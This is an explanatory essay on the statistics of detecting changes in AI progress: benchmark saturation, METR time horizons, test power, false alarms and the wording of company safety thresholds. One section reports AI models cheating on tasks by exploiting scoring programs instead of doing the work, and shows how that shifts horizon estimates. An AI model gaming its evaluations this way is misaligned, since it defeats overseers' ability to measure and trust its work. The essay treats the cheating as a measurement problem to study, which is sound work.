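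How much smaller depends on the correlation between the errors of the two growth rates. Standard errors worked out from the widths of METR's intervals give these rough results:

| Correlation of errors | p-value for the difference in growth rates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 |

METR's intervals don't show how strongly the errors in the two doubling-time estimates are correlated. An analyst could estimate this correlation with a bootstrap that calculates both doubling times in every round, using the same draw of shared tasks for each.

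A small p-value would show that the two task sets measure different growth rates, but not which set is better. If AI improved faster on the kinds of task that METR added, both estimates could be correct, each for a different kind of work. METR considers the new set an improvement overall and accepts that it measures something slightly different.

The problem will recur because METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. An analyst who joins old scores to scores from the new tasks could create a bend in the trend where the two sets meet. The remedy is to run some older models on the new tasks, as METR did in January for 14 of its 33 models.

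### How a test runs out of hard questions

Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty with ten questions at each, and every new model masters two more levels than the last. The first five models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The sixth and seventh improve just as much, but they also score 100 because the test has no harder questions, a problem called saturation.

Real tests usually flatten before 100%, often because some questions are faulty. The answer key may be wrong, or the scoring program may reject correct solutions. Suppose 8% of the questions are faulty and every model fails them, while each new model halves the error rate on the valid questions:

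| Valid questions solved | Published score | Halvings of the true error | Halvings of the published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.6% | – | – |
| 90% | 82.8% | 1 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 1 | 0.45 |
| 97.5% | 89.7% | 1 | 0.29 |

As the model's own errors shrink, the constant 8 points of false errors make up a growing share of the total. Log error, which corrects for the ceiling at 100%, therefore shows a slowdown that didn't happen.

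If the analyst knows that 8% of the questions are faulty, subtracting 8 points from every published error rate restores the steady trend. But if the analyst assumes 9%, the successive gains become 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 halvings, and steady progress looks like an acceleration. It is safer to find the faulty questions, remove them and rescore every model.

The 8% share is invented but not extreme, since METR dropped 15 of its 170 tasks (9%), though not all of them for faulty scoring.

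### Sixty benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest possible score. If they are indistinguishable but well short of that score, it calls this stagnation. The distinction matters when judging a claimed slowdown, because stagnation may reflect a limit of the models, whereas saturation reflects a limit of the test.

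Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to SE and near 0 when the gap is large relative to SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high.

This index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models bunched at 40% can produce as high a value as five models bunched at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that estimates of the true ceiling are rarely available.

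The count of 29 also depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85%. Their formula gives an index of 0.79, which is high. The ordinary standard error gives an index of 0.01, and the gap between the two models is statistically significant (p = 0.03). When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed.

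Saturated benchmarks made up 43% of those released in the previous 24 months and 55% of those older than five years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions separated the top models better. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, though only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

A better way to tell saturation from stagnation is to give the same models a harder test of the same skill. If newer models score clearly higher on it, the first test had too few hard questions to distinguish them. If the scores stay close together and well below the new test's maximum, a slowdown in that skill becomes more plausible.

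### The shape of the approach to the ceiling

It may also be possible to detect a slowdown from the way scores approach the ceiling. Suppose the lengths of a benchmark's tasks follow a bell curve on a log scale, as those of SWE-bench Verified seem to, and the best model's time horizon doubles at regular intervals. The best score then follows a cumulative bell curve over time:

score = Φ((a + b × t − μ) / s)

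Here a + b × t is the logarithm of the horizon at time t, and μ and s are the average and standard deviation of the log task lengths. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

This curve is symmetric, so the best score should take as long to rise from 50% to 84% as it took to rise from 16% to 50%. If the first rise took eight months and the growth rate then halved, the second would take sixteen. An analyst could therefore use the first half of a benchmark's history to predict the second half, and check whether scores rise more slowly than predicted.

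The proposed test pools several benchmarks because the signal is weak on any one. Pooling reduces random error but doesn't remove errors that most benchmarks share. If 8% of the tasks are faulty, the second rise takes 19% longer than the first even with steady growth. A few extremely long tasks also make a benchmark asymmetric. The test therefore needs a check for faulty tasks and a separate measurement of task lengths before anyone can interpret a slow finish as a slowdown.

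### Coding, mathematics and other skills

Even a test with many hard, valid questions measures only certain skills. In its comparison of eight curves, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, all but WeirdML, and it notes that those three concentrate on programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both areas, partly because a computer can check the answers. Automatic checking makes these areas well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

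WeirdML also involves writing code, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit a working solution and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting. The other explanation it offers is low statistical power, because the WeirdML series has little early data.

If low statistical power explains the straight trend on WeirdML, adding older models should eventually reveal the acceleration. If training explains it, the trend should stay straight with more data, and other tests with similar restrictions should also show no acceleration. Epoch AI's data aren't yet enough to distinguish between these explanations.

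If training is the cause, the trend of any general index depends on the mix of skills in it. Suppose coding scores rise by 20 points a year and all other scores by 8. A simple average that is 80% coding rises by 17.6 points a year. If its makers then reduce coding to half, the average rises by 14 points a year, which looks like a slowdown even though neither skill slowed.

METR's November update included more tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. That result measures the level of ability, so it doesn't show whether judgment is improving slowly. To find out, METR would need to give the same tasks to older models and estimate a growth rate.

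Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, is closer to how companies build models and gives a more dramatic example. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for a better result from the larger GPT-4.5. They have improved again since GPT-5.3.

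Someone tracking only perplexity would therefore have seen a plateau during the years when METR's time horizon grew from a few minutes to several hours. Zvi concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. However, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the plateau is a measurement artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which can affect perplexity. OpenAI also says it had little unseen text to test on.

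### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do on real research work, and that the gap is growing. His 80% horizons for OpenAI and Google are more than 30 times shorter than benchmark estimates. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Google's data cover only one period, so his claim that the gap is growing is based only on OpenAI's data.

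OpenAI's own figures support part of this argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a report from November, gives the share of research tasks that AI agents completed without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The best models already had time horizons of 12 hours or more on benchmarks in early 2026, but OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Naam is therefore right that the level of performance differs greatly between the benchmarks and OpenAI's tasks.

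The evidence on growth is less clear. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups, we can put METR's success curve through each month's figures and read off the horizon:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

Growth in OpenAI's data was close to METR's benchmark trend at 50% success, but far slower at 80%, the level that Naam uses. The curve of success against task length became flatter because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks. Whether the data support Naam's claim about growth therefore depends largely on the success rate chosen.

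This calculation is rough because each month has only two points, so the curve fits them perfectly and its shape can't be checked. The 80% horizons are also far below two hours, outside the range of the data. If the curve were equally steep in both months, the doubling time would be about 3.5 months at every success rate. Naam uses more detailed data, so the calculation doesn't refute his result, but that result needs checking at other success rates. The 80% horizon may still matter more to a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised.

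The set of tasks also changes from month to month. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The effect could be large, because agents succeeded on 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code to run and serve models. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of a workload made up of only these two kinds of task, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the models did not improve.

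The bias could also go the other way if researchers give better agents harder work of the same estimated length. Success rates would then rise too slowly, or even fall, while capability grows. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. The fairest test on workplace data would be to rerun older agents on a saved sample of recent requests.

OpenAI's way of scoring real work adds uncertainty. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a September post, used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left cases with uncertain outcomes out of its charts. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Naam says that OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so joining the two sets of figures could create a false bend in the trend.

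One answer to Naam is that workplace and benchmark hours are different units. METR's task lengths are based on how long skilled people take when they are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would account for 3.3 of the five doublings between the benchmark estimate and OpenAI's figure. If the difference stayed constant, it would not change the growth rate.

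METR's finding that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed is the main evidence on the other side. METR wasn't replying to Naam, and its finding concerns an index of benchmark scores, so they could both be right. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful analysis a less likely explanation. Naam objects that METR's public report left out the most compelling evidence because Anthropic required redactions. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but this is an argument about what caused the acceleration, not about whether it happened.

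OpenAI's internal benchmark results show no slowdown either. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's public estimate of 14 since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, OpenAI's rate implies a doubling every 3.7 months. The disagreement is therefore about how much of this improvement carries over to real work.

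The safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google, although AI has automated some components of the work. This finding agrees with Naam's view that benchmark gains haven't yet transformed research, but the report gives no growth rate for the length of tasks that AI can complete.

### How to count cheating

An AI model sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if such cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the cheating attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

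Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier, had a horizon of 12 hours. Compared with that, the lowest figure looks like a stall, the middle one implies that the horizon doubled about every two months, and the highest implies that it doubled about every month. METR did not consider these estimates robust, and the two larger ones are far above 16 hours, the longest horizon it trusts its tasks to measure.

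The way an analyst scores cheating can substantially change a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 6 honest successes, 8 honest failures and 6 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the analyst drops those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first two rules and longer under the third. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.69 for each doubling of task length, the highest and lowest horizons differ by a factor of 3.5. A flatter success curve makes the gap larger, and for a very strong model the tasks are too short to show where the curve crosses 50%.

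Each rule has a bias. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating can overstate it, because models may cheat most often on tasks they can't solve. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a pass, which isn't what a time horizon should describe.

Cheating distorts a trend mainly when its frequency changes over time. If every model cheats equally often, a consistent scoring rule shifts all the horizons by a similar amount and the slope hardly changes. If newer models are better at finding loopholes, counting cheating as failure flattens the trend, and counting it as success steepens it. An analyst should apply each rule to every model, including the old ones, and report the resulting growth rates. Closing the loophole and rerunning the models is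 better still, but METR can't rerun models that are no longer available.

### Public and private tasks

A model can also score too highly if its training data included the test. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, along with their solutions, so scores on the private tasks are a useful check. In Barry's sensitivity study for METR, leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

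Changing only Opus 4.6's time horizon, to 7 hours 11 minutes, is enough to change the conclusion about growth after o3. The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.6 rises from 122 to 163 days, and the apparent slowdown remains. This calculation is rough because the other models' horizons would also change a little.

Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. A jump like that could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of METR's public tasks. Barry thought the scores looked legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks that involve optimising code or models.

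Leaving out the public tasks removes tasks that a model might have seen, but it also removes all of RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 improved the most. Testing on new private tasks of the same kind could show whether the longer horizon comes from prior exposure or real skill. If Opus 4.6 did equally well on them, the longer horizon would reflect a real skill, though one that counts for less in METR's existing private tasks.

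## How long a slowdown must last to be detected

A slowdown takes time to show up in the data, even if everyone agrees on the models, the tasks and the scoring rule. An analyst can estimate in advance how many new records a test will need, and so how soon anyone could support a claim that growth has changed.

### The power of a slope test

Suppose growth changes on a known date, and companies then release n record-setting models at equal intervals, c of them a year. The standard error of the slope through the new records is

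SE = σ × c × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

where σ is the typical size of a residual. At the 5% level, the fitted slope must differ from the old growth rate by at least 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference δ has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all. Rearranging gives the number of records:

n(n² − 1) ≥ 94 × (σ × c / δ)²

If progress slows from 15 ECI points a year to 7.5, with eight records a year and residuals of 1 point, the right-hand side is 107. The left-hand side is 60 with four records and 120 with five, so the test needs five records, which span half a year. The test then has 84% power, compared with 55% for four records.

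With residuals of 2 points, the right-hand side is 428. The test needs eight records, which span about ten months.

| Fall in growth from 15 points a year | Residuals of 1 point | Residuals of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 5 records, 6 months | 8 records, 10.5 months |
| By a quarter | 8 records, 10.5 months | 12 records, 16.5 months |
| By a tenth | 14 records, 19.5 months | 23 records, 33 months |

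A halving is a reasonable slowdown to plan for. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model growth in time horizons as proportional to growth in computing power, so halving the growth in computing power also halves the growth in time horizons. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on the computing power available for experiments, but concede that this is contestable.

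A slowdown must last longer to be detected in METR's series. The four records of 2025 came about three months apart and scattered by 0.34 doublings around a trend of 3 doublings a year. If records keep arriving that often, detecting a halving of the trend's rate takes five records, or a year.

### Why the real wait is longer

These figures are lower limits. They are measured from the first record after the change, which may take weeks to arrive, and they assume the analyst already knows the noise, the old growth rate and the date of the change.

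If the analyst has to estimate the noise from the five new records alone, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18 and the power falls from 84% to about 52%. A sixth record brings the power back above 80%.

Uncertainty about the old growth rate matters more when the data are noisy. Suppose the analyst estimates that rate from eight records in the year before the change, and estimates the noise from both periods together. The test then needs six new records instead of five if the residuals are 1 point, and about 19 instead of eight if they are 2 points. Collecting 19 records takes more than two years. New records can't make up for a short baseline, because they don't reduce the uncertainty about the old rate.

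Searching for the date of the slowdown only modestly increases the number of records needed. If the analyst tries seven dates and divides the 5% significance threshold by seven, detecting the slowdown in the example with residuals of 1 point takes six records, provided that the true date is among the seven.

Records also become less frequent in a slowdown. If each record still beats the last by about two points, halving the growth rate halves the number of records to four a year. Three records then span half a year and give 76% power. A fourth record raises the power to almost 99% but takes another three months. If growth stops completely, the analyst has to test the waiting time since the last record instead.

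The ECI records around GPT-5's release are a more realistic example. With six records on each side of the release and the scatter those records showed, the test would have detected a slowdown about three quarters of the time if growth had halved. Those twelve records took 19 months to accumulate.

A slowdown that began in November 2026 would therefore be hard to confirm from the ECI before the summer of 2027, even if it halved growth. Anyone who announces it sooner needs other evidence, such as a known shortage of chips.

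### Noise, release frequency and the size of the change

Once there are more than a few records, the time T that a test needs is roughly

T ≈ (94 × σ² / (c × δ²))^(1/3)

At a fixed release frequency, detection time grows as the noise to the power two-thirds. Doubling the noise or halving the size of the change makes the wait about 1.6 times as long, while doubling the number of records a year shortens it by only a fifth. Detection time scales this way because information about the slope grows as the cube of the time, since a longer series has more points and also spreads them further apart.

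Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derived a similar law for a different problem. In their model of AI research, ideas arrive at random times, and an observer has to tell whether the arrival rate is steady or increasing. If each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, the number of ideas needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3) when ℓ is small, so halving ℓ multiplies that number by about 1.6, as before.

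Their examples show that a slowdown takes longer to detect when progress comes in a few large steps than when it comes in many small ones. Suppose the observer accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. If each idea improves AI by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take 6.6 months on average. If each idea doubles AI's capability, nine are enough, but they take 17.3 months. These times depend on the model's parameters and are not forecasts.

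Li and colleagues assume that the observer knows the initial rate. They suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who does not know it would need about 1.59 times as many ideas.

If the analyst knows the old trend line exactly and requires the new line to start from it, the number of records the slope test requires falls by the same factor, about 1.59 in a long series. In the example with 1-point residuals, it falls from five to three. But an analyst using this version of the test can mistake a one-time delay for a lasting slowdown, because both leave the new scores below the old line.

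### Simulated accelerations and false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an analyst could detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose at a constant rate and then suddenly faster, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept increasing at the old rate. The typical settings in their appendix are 600 models over ten years, 30 benchmarks, and random noise of 0.05 capability units (a little over one ECI point). They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped scores too close to 0% or 100%.

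The analysis in the simulation used only the benchmark scores. It estimated each model's capability from them, then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models' capabilities, choosing the bend's date as part of the fit. If the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeded a set threshold, the result counted as an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues varied the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times), the noise (from half to four times the baseline) and the share of models that sped up (25% or 100%). The method detected a doubling of growth within two to three months when noise was at the baseline and all models sped up. Detection was 27% faster on average when all models sped up than when a quarter did.

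That is much faster than the half-year in the power calculation, but detection was easier in the simulation in at least one way. Sixty simulated models a year followed the same trend, whereas the real ECI gets only one or two new records in two to three months. The printed formula adds noise to the models' capabilities only before the acceleration. This may be a misprint, but if the simulation did the same, that would also have made detection easier.

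The other reason the method detects accelerations quickly is that it produces many false positives. When Ho and colleagues simulated series with no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

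A threshold on the ratio of slopes causes false alarms because it ignores the standard error. A ratio of 2 from three noisy models counts as much as a ratio of 2 from thirty. The table shows how often the same kind of rule would report a halving in the ECI example if growth had stayed at 15 points a year:

| New records | Residuals of 1 point | Residuals of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 25% |
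| 4 | 2% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 7% |

A test that divides the change in slope by its standard error would have the same false alarm rate in every cell. The table also assumes that the date is fixed and the earlier slope is known. Ho and colleagues' method estimated both, which produces more false alarms.

A false alarm rate of 38% makes an alarm hard to interpret. Suppose growth has doubled in one series out of five and the method detects every case. Out of 100 series, it would report 20 real accelerations and about 30 false ones, so only 40% of the alarms would be correct. At a false alarm rate of 5%, 83% would be correct.

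### How noise and size affected the simulations

Raising the noise eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The two-thirds rule predicts a factor of 8^(2/3), or 4. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since the 4.1 is an average over several settings and the detection rule was not a slope test.

The effect of the acceleration's size fits the theory much less well. Ho and colleagues found that size made little difference to detection time, and that a fourfold acceleration was detected slightly faster than an eightfold one. In theory, a quadrupling changes the slope three times as much as a doubling, so it should take about half as long to detect. An eightfold acceleration should take just over a quarter as long as a doubling.

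One likely reason is that no method can estimate a new slope until a few new models have come out, so the detection time can't shrink much below two months. False alarms could also hide the effect of the acceleration's size. If random scatter alone often pushes the ratio past the threshold, many "detections" would have happened at about the same time however large the true acceleration was.

A very large acceleration may also have carried the models beyond the range of the available benchmarks, which were still getting harder at the old rate. That would explain why eightfold accelerations were no easier to detect than fourfold ones. The published results don't show which explanation is right. Ho and colleagues refer readers to their appendix for an analysis of the false alarms, but the appendix doesn't contain one. It also lists different accelerations (2.5 and 5 times) from those in the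 main text.

The simulations included no change smaller than a doubling, so they don't show that small changes are as easy to detect as large ones. Even if progress of 15 points a year stopped completely, the slope would change by no more than it does in a doubling.

### Checking after every release

People who follow AI progress check for a slowdown after every major release, rather than testing once on a date chosen in advance. Each check is another chance of a false alarm.

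Suppose an analyst tests for a change at the 5% level after each new record from the third to the tenth. If growth never changed, there is nearly a 25% chance of at least one false positive among the eight tests.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, so that each of the eight needs a p-value below about 0.006. In the example with residuals of 1 point, detecting a halving of growth with 80% power then takes six records instead of five. The extra six weeks is a small delay in return for being able to test repeatedly.

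If nobody knows how long the monitoring will last, the analyst can use a threshold that shrinks with each look. For the kth test, one choice is

threshold = 0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

The first test then uses 2.5%, the second 0.8%, the third 0.4% and so on. These thresholds never add up to more than 5%, however long the series becomes. The example still needs six records, when the power is 82%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. Their sequential designs account for how much successive tests overlap, so they lose less power than these simple rules. Ho and colleagues suggest that such methods could detect accelerations more reliably. Li and colleagues warn that their own error rates apply only to a single decision after a fixed number of ideas, and they leave repeated testing and an unknown starting date as open problems.

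Statistical corrections for multiple testing can't account for tests that nobody reports. If twenty commentators each check a different chart after a disappointing release and only the one who finds a stall writes about it, readers see a significant result without knowing about the other nineteen checks.

### How to show that growth has not slowed

An analyst can support a claim that growth held steady with an equivalence test, which makes a slowdown the null hypothesis. The analyst chooses a margin, the smallest fall in growth that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a fall at least that large.

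To test at the 5% level whether an important slowdown can be ruled out, the analyst calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change in growth. If the interval's lower end is above the margin for a slowdown, the data support the claim of no important slowdown. To claim that growth is unchanged, the analyst also needs the upper end to be below a margin for acceleration.

For the twelve ECI records around GPT-5's release, fitting separate lines before and after it gave a change in growth rate of +3.9 points a year (standard error 2.33, 90% interval −0.4 to +8.3). If the margin is a quarter of the earlier growth rate, or 3.6 points a year, this interval rules out a slowdown of that size. It doesn't show that growth was steady, because it also includes accelerations of more than a quarter.

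The result depends on the same choices as the original test. If the lines have to meet at GPT-5's release, the test against a 25% fall in growth gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold, though the data still rule out a halving. If the analyst leaves out OpenAI's Pro versions and rebuilds the list of records up to April 2026, even a halving remains possible. The claim that growth did not halve after GPT-5 is therefore well supported only when the series includes the Pro versions.

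The margin is unavoidable because no finite set of records can rule out every slowdown, however small. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for their model, showing that no test with a fixed sample can reliably detect a slowdown that can be arbitrarily close to steady growth.

Ruling out a smaller slowdown takes more data. With residuals of 1 point and eight records a year, seven new records would rule out a 25% fall in the growth rate about 80% of the time if growth had not changed. Ruling out a 10% fall would take 13 records, or about a year and a half. These figures again assume that the analyst knows the old growth rate and the noise level.

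### Safety thresholds based on a change in trend

AI companies have made commitments that depend on this kind of test. Their safety policies list capabilities that would require stronger precautions, and one of these is the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording at three companies:

| Company and version | Growth that crosses the threshold | Compared with |
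|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate, plausibly due to automated research | Expected growth without significant AI contributions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating", with AI used to speed up development | Historical rates |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |

The threshold in the table is a "Critical" one under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

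Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They show that three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months of normal progress, a gain of 12 months, which is the same gain as a year at twice the normal rate.

The baseline has to come from a fixed period. Suppose growth starts at 10 points a year and rises by half every year, to 15, 22.5, 33.8 and 50.6. After four years, growth is more than five times as fast as in the first year. But it is always 1.5 times as fast as in the previous year, so a test that uses the previous year as its baseline would never reach even a threshold of 2. Such a test would miss a gradual slowdown in the same way.

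The threshold also depends on which fixed period is used as the baseline. If growth roughly doubled in 2024, as several fits suggest, a baseline from before the change sets a threshold about half as high as one from after it.

According to Anthropic, version 3 of its policy referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.1 clarified that doubling the rate of progress does not mean doubling researchers' productivity. The wording in the table, from version 3.2, instead compares growth with what the company would expect without AI's help. This comparison is closer to the real concern, but nobody can observe growth without AI's help, and the company's estimate of it could change over time.

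Anterola and colleagues applied their rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in Anthropic's report. In the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the score rose from 145 to 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. They skipped Opus 4.6 because it was less than three months old. Their baseline was the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below 5.

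This ratio compares two slopes, each based on two models, and estimates of this kind caused false alarms in the simulations. If each score has an independent error of about 1 point, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 2.0 to 3.3, which excludes 5 but only just excludes 2. With Anthropic's own figure of 13.6 points a year for its earlier trend, the ratio would be 3.2.

A threshold of 5 is easy to test because reaching it in three months requires about 16 points more than the trend predicts. A threshold of 2 requires only about 4 extra points. If each score has an error of 2 points, measurement error alone would cause a false alarm about 8% of the time, so a threshold of 2 needs a period longer than three months.

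The drawback of a high threshold is delay. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI's threshold is too permissive, comes too late and isn't measurable. It proposes that companies halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. A fixed level requires no baseline and can give an earlier warning. But two months of work is roughly 330 hours, about 20 times the longest horizon METR trusts its January 2026 tasks to measure.

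Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their rule measures progress made before the newest model could help with research. A company could also postpone a release to avoid crossing the threshold. The researchers suggest having outside auditors measure models before release, which would also shorten the wait for new data.

### A protocol for a new claim

The following steps apply to a claimed slowdown. For a claimed acceleration, reverse the direction of the change.

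1. Decide whether the claim is that growth is slower than before, slower than forecast or at zero. Name the scale, the baseline period and the date of the supposed change.
2. Choose the smallest fall in growth that would matter, such as a quarter or a half.
3. Write down which models and tasks count and how to score them, before looking at the newest results.
4. Calculate how many new records a test needs for 80% power. If there aren't that many yet, say when there should be, and check how long it has been since the last record.
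5. Fit the lines and calculate the change in growth, using a multiplier that suits the number of models. If the date came from looking at the data, correct for the search. If this is one of a series of checks, use a stricter threshold.
6. Run two tests, one against no change and one against the smallest fall that would matter.
7. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices of models, tasks and scoring rules, and publish every result.

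The two tests in step 6 lead to one of four conclusions:

| Do the data show that growth fell? | Do they rule out a fall that matters? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Growth slowed, possibly by enough to matter |
| Yes | Yes | Growth slowed, but not by enough to matter |
| No | Yes | There was no slowdown large enough to matter |
| No | No | It is too early to tell |
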